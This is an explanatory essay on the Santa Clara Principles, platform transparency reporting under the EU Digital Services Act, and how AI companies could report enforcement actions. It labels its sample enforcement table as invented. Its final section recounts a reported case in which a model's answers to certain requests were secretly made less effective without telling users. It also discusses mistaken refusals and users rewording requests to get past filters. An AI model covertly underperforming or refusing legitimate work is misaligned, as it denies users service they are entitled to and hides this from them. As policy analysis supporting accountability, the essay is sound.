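# The Santa Clara Principles and platform transparency reports as models for AI transparency

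## What the Santa Clara Principles ask for and how platform reporting began

The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation are a voluntary standard for online platforms. Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts may stay on a service. The standard covers what a company should publish about its moderation, what it should tell users when it removes their posts or suspends their accounts, and how those users can contest the decision. A small group of civil-liberties organisations and scholars issued the first version in 2018, and a larger, more international coalition rewrote it in 2021.

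The principles grew out of an older practice, the transparency report, in which a company regularly publishes figures on government requests, on its enforcement of its own rules, or on both. Search engines, phone companies and social networks publish these reports, as does the AI company Anthropic. The *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025), kept by the digital-rights group Access Now, lists 2024 as the year of Anthropic's first report.

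### The first reports counted government demands

Pressure for transparency reports began after Yahoo gave user data to the Chinese government, which then imprisoned the dissidents Wang Xiaoning and Shi Tao. According to the *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, the outrage led to the creation of the Global Network Initiative. The initiative holds technology companies to a set of principles that includes public transparency.

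Google, which had committed to the Initiative, published the first figures in April 2010. They covered July to December 2009 and showed, by country, how often government agencies had asked the company to hand over user data or remove content. Chief legal officer David Drummond promised updates every six months in Google's launch post, *Greater transparency around government* (2010), and predicted that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship". Brazil made the most requests for data, with 3,663, followed by the United States with 3,580, according to Marketplace's *Google unveils censorship user data requests* (2010). The figures omitted China because its government treats censorship demands as state secrets.

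The first release also gave the number of removal requests that Google had not complied with, and the second, in September 2010, gave the percentage that it had. Brazil had made 398 removal requests in the first half of that year, and Google had fully or partly complied with 67.6 percent of them, according to Netimperative's *Google censorship tools reveals Govt. attempts to block data* (2010). (The figure has since suffered in transmission: Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, write that Google complied with 68 of the requests, which looks like the percentage, rounded.)

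Brazil had the most removal requests in the first release, but the raw counts could not show whether it censored more than other countries. The OpenNet Initiative's *Is Brazil the censorship capital of the Internet?* (2010) raised that question within days. Most of the Brazilian requests concerned Orkut, a Google social network popular in Brazil. CTV News' *Brazil gov't leads all in Google content removal requests* later added a second reason for the high count, the country's strict election laws, which produce many requests during campaigns. Comparing countries requires a denominator, which here might have been the number of Orkut users or posts in each country.

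For three years only a few companies followed Google, among them LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter. Then in the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and customers began to doubt what American companies did with their data. Within a year almost all the major online services were publishing reports, and phone and cable companies had joined them, according to *Case Study #3*, a history by the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America. The companies also fought for permission to publish basic numbers on national-security requests, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 gave them some of what they wanted.

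Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on Access Now's index, count 6 reporting companies in 2012, more than 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021. The 2012 figure is uncertain, because *Mixed traditions*, an article on telecommunications reporting that also relies on Access Now, counts two companies in 2012 and 71 in 2020. The totals also include companies that had stopped reporting. In *Going dark*, Access Now complained in 2019 that Medium and DreamHost had each released a single report in five years.

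### From government demands to company rules

These counts are also limited because the index at first included only companies that published data on government requests, as Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025) explains. Nearly all of those listed revealed nothing about how they enforced their own rules, which the index did not require.

The two kinds of reporting let the public scrutinize different parties. When a court orders Google to take down a video, the state has made the decision, and a published count of such orders shows the public how often it does so. When a marketplace closes a shop for selling factory goods as handmade, the company has written the rule, found the breach and imposed the penalty, and it alone holds the records. A government office can also flag a post as a breach of the platform's own rules, using the same button as any other user. If the company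 then removes the post as an ordinary violation, the public may never learn that the state was involved.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was the first company to report on its own enforcement, in July 2015. Its *2014 Transparency Report* (2015) covers both official requests for information and enforcement of Etsy's own rules. Etsy received 41 official requests for information about members during 2014 and produced information in response to 32. In the same year it closed 168,288 accounts for breaking its rules, not counting intellectual-property cases. Those rules were by far the more likely reason for a seller to lose an account. Etsy had received 305,762 flags, which are reports or alerts that a listing or account might break the rules. Two thirds came from members and one third from Etsy's software, and staff reviewed 73 percent of them by hand. The report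 does not include the number of closures Etsy later reversed.

Twitter added some data on its own rules in February 2016, but the largest services did not publish comprehensive reports on content moderation until 2018. YouTube released its first in April, according to New America's *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (2019), and Facebook and Twitter followed later that year.

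### The 2018 principles

By then outsiders were trying to settle what such a report should contain. On 2 February 2018 a private workshop met in Santa Clara, California, alongside a content moderation conference organised by Santa Clara University's High Tech Law Institute. The participants released their text on 7 May, at a second conference in Washington. Four organisations (the ACLU Foundation of Northern California, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute) wrote it with four individual experts, Irina Raicu, Nicolas Suzor, Sarah Myers West and Sarah T. Roberts. *Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018) presents the principles as a starting point and a set of minimum levels, under three headings.

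The **Numbers** principle asks companies to publish how many posts they removed and how many accounts they suspended, temporarily or permanently, for breaking their content guidelines, and how many posts and accounts were flagged. Companies should break these figures down by the rule at issue, the format of the content, the source of the flag, and the location of flaggers and affected users. They should release the data regularly, ideally every quarter, under an open licence and in a machine-readable format.

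**Notice** is the message telling a user what action the company took and how to contest it. It should identify the post, cite the specific clause the company applied and explain how the company found the content. If a government flagged the post, the notice should disclose this unless the law forbids it, but private individuals who flag content should generally stay anonymous. Users should still be able to read the notice after losing access to their account, so the company shouldn't leave it only in an inbox that requires logging in.

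The Santa Clara Principles ask companies to let users appeal an enforcement action, which means asking the company to review it. A person or panel not involved in the first decision should carry out the review, and the user should be able to submit further information. The company should then tell the user the result, with enough reasoning to make it understandable. The Principles add that independent external review might become important in the long term.

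The Numbers section did not call for any figures on appeals or reversals, so a company could publish every number on the list without showing how often its decisions had been wrong.

In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation used its annual scorecard of technology companies, *Who Has Your Back?*, to collect endorsements of the principles. The Santa Clara Principles coalition lists twelve endorsers: Apple, Facebook, GitHub, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. The coalition counts Instagram and YouTube separately from their owners, Facebook and Google. Endorsing the principles required little of a company, and few of the twelve went on to meet them in full.

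### Why the coalition rewrote them

The coalition gives three reasons for the revision. First, only a few groups, all based in the United States, had written the original with the individual experts, and allies elsewhere, particularly in the Global South, objected that it missed problems they faced. Second, platforms no longer just removed posts. They also used algorithms to move some content lower in the feed, and they moderated paid content with little openness. Third, when the COVID-19 pandemic sent human moderators home, companies relied more on automated tools, and some suspended appeals.

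An open call for comments followed in 2020 and 2021, with group consultations in Africa, Latin America, India and North America. The coalition has published differing counts of the response. The principles refer to more than 50 organisations and individuals, the Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* to more than 40, and EFF to nearly 30 in-depth submissions from roughly 18 countries. EFF's figure may leave out people who only attended a workshop.

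Platforms also took part, and at least one of their requests matches the final text. GitHub, which hosts software code, argued that a detailed notice can be counterproductive when the account belongs to a spammer or a botnet. The coalition turned down many requests from civil-society groups. Many of these groups asked for figures on how fast platforms remove content, but the coalition left these out because pressure to act quickly could lead companies to remove too much. It also considered covering recommendation and autocomplete systems but judged this unworkable because such systems act so often and in so many contexts.

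The hardest question was how to treat companies of different sizes. A longer list of duties might be manageable only for the richest platforms, and so protect them from competitors. The coalition therefore dropped the idea of a minimum that every company must meet. The revised principles are a benchmark for judging a company's practice, and the coalition expects some companies to exceed it and others to fall short.

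### The 2021 text

Fourteen organisations signed the new version, published on 8 December 2021. The three US advocacy groups and New America remained, joined by Access Now, ARTICLE 19, InternetLab, Ranking Digital Rights, Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales and others. New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021) discloses that Apple, Facebook, Google and Twitter were funders of the think tank's work, though they did not directly fund the paper.

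Five "foundational" principles apply to every company, whatever its size or age:

- **Human rights and due process:** the company considers both at every stage of moderation, and uses automated removal only when it has high confidence in the tool.
- **Understandable rules:** users can find clear rules in one place, with examples of what the company allows and forbids.
- **Cultural competence:** moderators know the language and the political and social context of what they judge.
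- **State involvement:** users learn when a government had a hand in action against them.
- **Integrity and explainability:** the company monitors the accuracy of its decisions and, ideally, opens its systems to outside audit.

Numbers, Notice and Appeal remain as three "operational" principles, written for the largest or most mature companies. The toolkit suggests measuring maturity by user base, time in the market, technical capability, geographic spread and capitalisation. A company that cannot yet meet one of the principles should explain why and estimate when it will.

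Much of the expansion comes from the 2021 text's definition of "action" as any enforcement step a company takes against a user's content or account for breaking its rules. This includes removal, temporary or permanent suspension, and algorithmic downranking, so a company that replaces removals with less visible penalties still has to report those penalties. "Content" now includes advertising. Rogoff and Maréchal report in *Santa Clara Principles 2.0* that their organisation, Ranking Digital Rights, had pressed for this extension.

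The list of figures grew as well, and the gap over appeals closed:

| Subject | Main figures in the 2021 text | In the 2018 text |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | Content actioned and accounts suspended, by rule and by country or region | Removals and suspensions only |
| Appeals | Number of appeals; number or share that succeeded and failed, with separate figures where automated tools made the first flag | None |
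| Reinstatements without appeal | Posts and accounts the company restored after spotting its own mistake | None |
| Automated tools | Accuracy rates, including changes over time and differences between languages and types of content; also when and how the company uses the tools, and under what human oversight | An explanation of use, without accuracy rates |
| State requests | Requests by country; the body behind each; whether a court was involved; how many led to action; whether the basis was company rules or local law | Governments as one source of flags |
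| Flags | Total received; number traced to bots; breakdown by alleged violation and source | Totals and breakdowns, but nothing on bots |
| Special cases | Hate-speech enforcement by targeted group, where apparent; removals during crises | None |

Readers can use the appeal figures to calculate an overturn rate, the share of appeals in which the company reverses its decision. That rate covers only decisions that users contested. The count of reinstatements without appeal includes some of the other errors, those the company noticed itself. The line on state requests covers formal legal orders as well as the in-between case described earlier, in which a government flags content under the company's own rules.

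The requirements for notice also became stricter. A notice should now arrive promptly, be in the user's language, and give any deadline for appeal. It should also name the state body behind a request, unless the law forbids it. Companies may make exceptions, and the text gives spam, phishing and malware as examples. The only firm condition is that a company set out its exceptions clearly in its rules, which leaves much to the company's judgment.

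Appeals should now also be open to users who flagged content the company decided to leave up. Reviewers should know the relevant language and culture, and companies should consider a faster track for urgent cases, such as political posts during an election. If a company cannot offer every kind of appeal, it should prioritize appeals of removals and suspensions.

The last part of the Santa Clara Principles asks governments not to use companies' moderation systems to silence dissenters or political opponents. Governments should let companies publish state requests unless a ban on doing so has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. They should also publish their own figures on the removals they request, including requests from regional and local bodies. The Santa Clara Principles state that they "are not designed to provide a template for regulation", but they invite governments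 to consider regulatory measures that would encourage transparency. The European Union has since gone further by requiring moderation reports under its Digital Services Act.

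## What platform transparency reports achieved and where they fell short

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used its 2019 scorecard, *Who Has Your Back?* by Crocker, Gebhart and colleagues, to collect endorsements of the principles and to rate companies' policies. It assessed 16 large platforms in six categories, with a star for each. Eleven had committed to let users appeal removals and suspensions, and EFF counted nine that met its criteria for reporting government takedown requests. Only four promised adequate notice, so on several platforms users could appeal a removal but had no assurance of being told about it. Only Reddit, which earned all six stars, published the number of appeals it received.

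Even these scores were generous, because Crocker and colleagues judged companies by their public commitments. Apple, for example, earned two stars for promising to include figures on government takedowns in future reports.

Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports?*, checked 13 reports from ten companies against the full list of figures in the 2021 principles and found that none complied fully. Companies did best at reporting government demands. Every report except Twitch's gave the number of state requests by country, though Amazon's covered only requests for user data. Companies did much worse at reporting their own decisions. Only Snapchat gave complete figures for the content it removed and the accounts it suspended, by rule and by country. Apple and Amazon published nothing on removals under their own rules. Eight of the 13 reports had no total for appeals,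 and none had figures on appeals against automated flags or on flags traced to bots.

The timing was somewhat unfair to the companies, because Urman and Makhortykh began with the reports available in November 2021, a month before the revised principles came out, though they added later ones up to August 2022. But the 2018 version already called for figures on removals, suspensions and flags, and most companies fell short of that version too.

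### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires much of what the principles request. When a platform restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. It must also let users complain about its decisions, and it must publish regular reports on its moderation. These duties correspond closely to the Notice, Appeal and Numbers principles, although the resemblance alone doesn't show that EU lawmakers copied them.

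The DSA also requires platforms to send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission maintains. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have done this since September 2023, and the requirement has applied to other platforms since February 2024.

The compulsory reports soon showed how few moderators X, formerly Twitter, had for some EU languages. Its first DSA report, covering late August to October 2023, broke down its moderators by language. Bommasani and colleagues found that X had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Italian, Latvian and Polish. A full comparison would need the number of posts in each language, but two people working ordinary hours cannot cover a language around the clock, and Italian and Polish are among the EU's most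 widely spoken.

### Thin evidence of changed conduct

It is much harder to show that such disclosures change what companies do. Parsons (2017), in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, studied telecommunications companies and called their reports "somewhat effective", partly because they had changed corporate behaviour. He also found that companies will not necessarily produce comparable reports when politics is calm, and that even comparable reports may conceal as much as they reveal. Urman and Makhortykh also cite his concern that governments can learn from the reports how to extract information from companies.

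Most of the documented changes in content moderation were to what companies disclosed or promised users. Between EFF's 2018 and 2019 scorecards, Facebook and Reddit committed to fuller notice, and Pinterest made its report more detailed. Bommasani and colleagues report that Twitter revised its reporting after New America and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a toolkit. Outside scoring and advice may have contributed more to these changes than the reports themselves did. None of this work measured whether companies then made fewer wrongful removals.

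### Why the figures are hard to interpret

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to ask for. The legal scholar Daphne Keller has long advocated transparency, but asks in *Some Humility About Transparency* what kind people really want. Keller and Levy (2022) argue in *Getting Transparency Right* that identifying which information matters most and how to get it is complicated. Even simple counts depend on assumptions. If a company closes an account that holds 500 posts, it could report one enforcement action or 501.

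**Missing denominators.** A count of removals can rise because users break the rules more often, because the company catches more violations, or because the service has grown. Dividing by the number of users corrects only for growth. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives per-user figures for the second half of 2025. Pinterest sent the EU database about two statements of reasons per monthly user, TikTok just under one, and X about one for every 300 users. These figures don't show that Pinterest's users break the rules most often, because the gap could also come from stricter rules, better detection or a different way of counting.

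Prevalence estimates address this problem. A company draws a random sample of the content users have viewed, has reviewers check it, and reports what share broke the rules. If reviewers find five violations in 10,000 views, the prevalence is 0.05 percent. Meta has published such estimates for several of its rules since 2018. They are more informative than removal counts because they include violations the company missed at first. But the company still writes the rules and usually judges the sample. And because the sample contains only content people could see, the estimate doesn't measure how much the company removed by mistake.

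Companies' definitions of "automated" have been a particular problem. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. TikTok reported that 45 percent of its removals of non-advertising content were automatic, but in the database the share was 95 percent, for a period that only partly overlapped. Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of automatic removal but didn't mark a single database record as fully automated. Meta may have reasoned that a human is in some sense involved because staff check the tools' accuracy afterwards. Trujillo and colleagues disagreed, since no human takes part in the decision itself.

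X's database records did not match its own report. In the report, X attributed 36.5 percent of its actions on content and 74.3 percent of its actions on accounts to automated tools. In the database, it marked none of its decisions as automated, even though it recorded making every one on the day the content appeared. It also labelled 99.8 percent of the records as concerning synthetic media.

**Outsiders can't verify the figures.** The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, complains in *Platform Transparency Reports* that users and researchers must take companies at their word. Researchers can now compare a company's report with the DSA database and find contradictions, but the company supplies both, so they can't tell which figure is right when the two differ, and both could be wrong even if they agree.

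Meta commissioned the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021, and in May 2022 published EY's conclusion that the figures were fairly stated. An audit of this kind can establish that a company calculated its figures by its own stated method, but it doesn't test whether the method measures the right thing or whether Meta should have removed a given post.

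In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that reformers have concentrated too much on individual posts and the right to appeal. She contends that on a large platform the important choices come earlier, when the company designs its product, sets the thresholds of its automated tools and divides resources among languages and types of harm. A company could explain each removal to the user without explaining any of those choices.

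The early database supports her claim. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 99.8 percent of the decisions it examined were based on the platform's own terms rather than on law. Platforms could describe the facts of each case, but Google Shopping used the same standard text in 99.5 percent of its records, and Facebook cited a breach of section 3.2 for every violation of its terms. Readers therefore learned very little about the cases, or the system behind them, from millions of individual explanations.

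A user who loses an account still needs individual notice and appeal, but Douek's argument is a reason to publish information about the moderation system as well. X's staffing figures are a good example of what that information can reveal.

### Voluntary reporting declines

These weaknesses mattered more once companies began to lose interest. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting by major platforms since 2021. By February 2024, X had stopped updating the transparency centre that Twitter had built up over a decade. X did publish a new global report in September 2024, nearly two years after Elon Musk bought the company. In the meantime, it had kept filing the reports that EU law required.

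In the United States, transparency mandates face a constitutional obstacle because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Goldman (2021), in *Talk Notes on the Constitutionality of Transparency Requirements for Internet Services*, discusses laws in Florida and Texas that require platforms to publish their editorial standards and explain some of their decisions. Such mandates appeal both to Democrats, who want platforms to remove more content, and to Republicans, who want them to remove less. Goldman suspects that the mandates are most likely meant to control content indirectly and generate material for lawsuits.

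The clearest defeat came in California, where a 2022 law required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they forced a company to give its opinion on contested political questions. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

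The ruling makes it difficult for states to compel platforms to publish enforcement numbers for each rule, which the Santa Clara Principles call for. A state that names politically contested rules in its statute now risks losing in court, though the ruling doesn't bar every disclosure law.

### The first reports on the EU's templates

The EU took the opposite course and standardised the reports. From July 2025 the largest platforms had to use common templates with fixed categories and machine-readable files. The first full set covers the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compared the reports of eight social media platforms with their 630 million database records for the same months. Most of those records concern actions that a platform took on its own initiative under its own terms. For such actions the two sources should match:

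| Platform | Records in the EU database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
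| X | None | 20.9 million |

The figures in Facebook's, Instagram's and Pinterest's reports come reasonably close to those in the database. YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as it had recorded in the database, although its figures for advertisements almost agreed. X has submitted records only about illegal content, so its ordinary enforcement is missing from the database. Trujillo and colleagues rated X's database records the worst of the eight platforms' and its report among the best, and they suspect that separate teams prepare the records and the report.

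Some platforms also sent their records late. The DSA requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay", and LinkedIn and Snapchat did so almost immediately. But X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days.

A template can also leave a term unclear. Under the DSA, a platform's number of active users determines whether it faces the strictest duties. YouTube reported 47 million signed-in users a month in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Its owner, Google, blamed unclear guidance and the difficulty of tracking one person across several devices.

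Still, the templates made companies publish figures they might not have volunteered. Platforms must now report both the accuracy of their automated tools and their recall, which is the share of actual violations the tools catch. YouTube reported 98.9 percent accuracy on user content and 0.15 percent recall. Taken at face value, its tools missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations. Accuracy can still be high because most content breaks no rules. If one video in a hundred broke a rule, a tool that flagged nothing would be 99 percent accurate. YouTube's recall for advertisements was above 99.9 percent, so the low figure for user content may come from how the company calculated it. Facebook's figures are easier to believe and also show high accuracy with much lower recall, at 100 percent after rounding and 52 percent.

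The templates call for these measures in all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram reported them for every language, while X reported them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest broke them down by neither language nor country. Trujillo and colleagues recommend using software to check every report against the template before publication. This would catch errors such as a wrong language code or a missing file, but it would not detect false numbers.

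The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. It imposed the first such fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three transparency failures: misleading "verified" badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not cover the gaps in X's moderation figures.

### Disabled accounts at Meta

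Closing an account is the most severe penalty a platform can impose. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) reports more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations a month in the EU database for late 2025, with Meta responsible for the vast majority of both. These totals don't show how many were mistakes, but an error rate of 1% would mean 100,000 mistaken terminations a month.

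Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that the company created to review its moderation decisions, took its first case on a permanent ban in 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 4 June 2026) concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, whose owner had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Meta's public rules also contradicted each other, with one page setting a 30-day restriction after five violations and another after ten.

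The case drew more than 750 public comments, largely from users who had lost their accounts. Many wrote that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they had received no explanation or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so readers can't estimate an error rate from these comments, and the Oversight Board calls many of them anecdotal. The Board has no authority to hear such complaints as appeals, but it concluded that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process again.

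The Board then set out what platforms should publish about disabled accounts:

- the total, with bans for a single grave violation (and the rule behind them) kept apart from bans for accumulated violations;
- the number disabled after a government or law enforcement agency asked for a review;
- the number the company also referred to law enforcement, and the policies those users had broken;
- a breakdown of all this by region and language.

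Because the case was a pilot, these are guiding principles and not formal recommendations to Meta. The third item covers police referrals, the reports a company makes to the authorities on its own initiative. The Santa Clara Principles cover requests from the state but not these referrals, and among the 13 transparency reports that Urman and Makhortykh examined, only Twitch's mentioned any. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier complaint by the Board that transparency reports underrepresent platforms' dealings with law enforcement. The Board's list omits appeals and reinstatements, which readers would need to estimate how many bans were wrong.

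Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud, denied their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for explanations and human review.

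Meta replied that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. The new tools may well be better, but readers can't convert 13 percent into a number of wrongful bans without knowing the staff's error rate. They also can't tell whether "mistakes" includes wrongful bans that users never managed to appeal, because Meta didn't define the term.

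## How to write an enforcement report for an AI service

AI companies started reporting later than the platforms did, so they can still avoid some of these problems. Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in February 2024, when they proposed Foundation Model Transparency Reports. They asked developers of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, to publish regular, structured reports while the industry was young. They drew six design principles from the record of social media reporting.

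Platform reports generally met three of Bommasani and colleagues' six design principles. They put the information in one place, arranged it under predictable headings and, at their best, gave readers enough context to interpret it. They generally failed the other three, because companies chose for themselves what to include, did not use a common format and often left out how they had calculated a figure. To fix this, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a fixed list of 100 questions from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that most of them had created. A developer that won't answer a question should still list it in the report and, if possible, explain why it won't answer.

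A fixed list of questions doesn't guarantee true answers. *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (Bernard 2024) points out that, without mandatory independent access or audits, outsiders will be no better able to check these reports than they are to check the platforms' reports.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the new edition has many rewritten questions and added companies. It covers statistics on how developers enforce their usage policies, but no longer includes the old questions on whether developers justify their enforcement to users and let them appeal. A company could therefore score full marks on enforcement without doing either, so a drafter still needs the Santa Clara Principles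 for both.

### What to count

Platforms act mostly on posts and accounts, but an AI service can refuse a request, block it with separate software, warn the user, pass the request to a weaker model, suspend the account, or cut off a business customer that has built its own product on the model. A report should count each type of action separately, without combining them into a total. Suppose one person tries the same forbidden request 30 times and receives 30 blocks, a warning and a suspension. A combined total would include 32 actions against that person, but only one for cutting off a business customer with a million users of its own.

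The unit can also depend on whether a business labels each of its users with an identifier. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for its API, the interface through which businesses connect their own software to its models. If a business uses identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user it suspects, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation. As more businesses adopt identifiers, the count of suspended organisations could fall and the count of suspended users rise, even if misuse doesn't change.

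A company should count every suspension and cut-off, since these are the most severe actions, and list the number of warnings separately. For blocked and rerouted requests, it should give both the number of requests and the number of accounts they came from, since a few persistent users can produce most of the requests.

Refusals by the model are harder to count. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, distinguishes usage policies, which bind users, from model behaviour policies, which determine what the model will do. A model may decline a request that breaks no usage rule, and some refusals are mistakes. Software that blocks a request can log the event, but a model declines in ordinary prose, sometimes while answering part of the question. The company therefore needs another classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to find the refusals. Publishing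 them as an estimated share of requests is more honest than publishing them as an exact count of enforcement actions.

Many services run on another company's model. Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* asks such a service to separate the prompts its own software denied from those the underlying model refused. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, an industry guide to reporting on child safety, says companies should also separately count red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Otherwise a company that tests its model more thoroughly will appear to have more dangerous users. The guide treats counts of rejected prompts and closed conversations as optional, but a report without them would leave out most of the enforcement that users experience on most AI services.

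### The table of numbers

Each row of the main table should give the action, the rule, how the company found the violation, the product, and the country. It should then give the count, the denominator, and the numbers of appeals and reversals.

The rule column is hard to compare across companies. Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, including 69 in Anthropic's and 46 in OpenAI's. A company can cite its own clause and add a broad category, such as fraud, that other companies also use. It should also date any change to its rules, since a new rule can raise the number of enforcement actions even if users' behaviour stays the same.

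The detection column matters more for AI services than for platforms. Private chats usually have no bystander to flag them, so AI companies depend heavily on automated tools. For business customers, the country column needs a note on whether it refers to the customer or the customer's users.

This table is an invented example for one quarter. The company doesn't exist and none of the figures are real.

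| Action | Rule | How found | Product and country | Count | Denominator | Appeals decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | Malware | Classifier | Chat app, Canada | 120,000 (from 9,000 accounts) | 600 million requests | Not offered | Not applicable |
| Requests sent to a weaker model | Malware | Classifier | Chat app, Canada | 60,000 (from 7,000 accounts) | 600 million requests | Not offered | Not applicable |
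| Accounts warned | Fraud | Classifier | Chat app, Canada | 5,000 | 4 million active accounts | 150 | 30 |
| Accounts suspended | Fraud | Classifier, then staff | Chat app, Canada | 2,000 | 4 million active accounts | 400 | 100 |
| Business customers cut off | Fraud | Staff investigation | API, Canada | 12 | 8,000 customers | 4 | 1 |

The company suspended one account in 2,000 for fraud. Users won 100 of the 400 appeals, an overturn rate of 25 percent, but the other 1,600 suspended users never appealed. Many of them may have been guilty, and others may have given up or missed the notice.

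The company can learn more by having staff recheck a random sample of the suspensions that weren't appealed. If they recheck 200 and find six mistakes, the error rate in that group is about 3 percent, or 48 of the 1,600. Adding the 100 reversals gives an estimated 148 mistakes, or 7.4 percent of all suspensions. Because the sample is small, the true number could easily be half or double the 48. The total also leaves out any mistakes among the 300 appeals the company rejected.

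The table also leaves out any misuse the company missed. Bommasani and colleagues suggest estimating it by random sampling, as social media companies do, but this is harder for a chatbot. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one violation, and the company would have to examine a million to find about a hundred. Having staff read a million private conversations would be expensive and intrusive. A classifier could make the first pass, but its errors would affect the prevalence estimate, so the company should also report how often the classifier flags harmless conversations and how often it misses violations.

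### Notice

People can see when a platform has removed their post, but they may not notice when an AI company sends their request to a weaker model. They still get an answer, and may blame a poor one on the technology. In early 2026, OpenAI sent some requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its coding models, to a weaker model. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted OpenAI as saying it planned to notify people it was rerouting after cybersecurity checks. By April, according to the developer guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), the product showed a notice.

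Anthropic went further on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. In a passage of the 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, Anthropic described safeguards against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models. Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage at length. In the original card, Anthropic ruled out switching to a less capable model, though some coverage, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), describes the hidden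 measure as such a switch.

Anthropic had disclosed the practice, the kind of request it covered and a figure with a denominator. But users couldn't tell whether it had happened to them, and so couldn't contest it. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes the reaction from AI researchers, including some former Anthropic employees. Within about a day the company apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible.

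The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how Anthropic now handles flagged requests. In the apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Claude Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason and a category.

The usual objection to notice is that a user who learns that a request has triggered a filter can reword it until it gets through. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it explained its mistake, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. Hidden safeguards can be narrower, which had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. After the reversal, it warned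 that users might see more false positives, so legitimate users bear some of the burden of notice.

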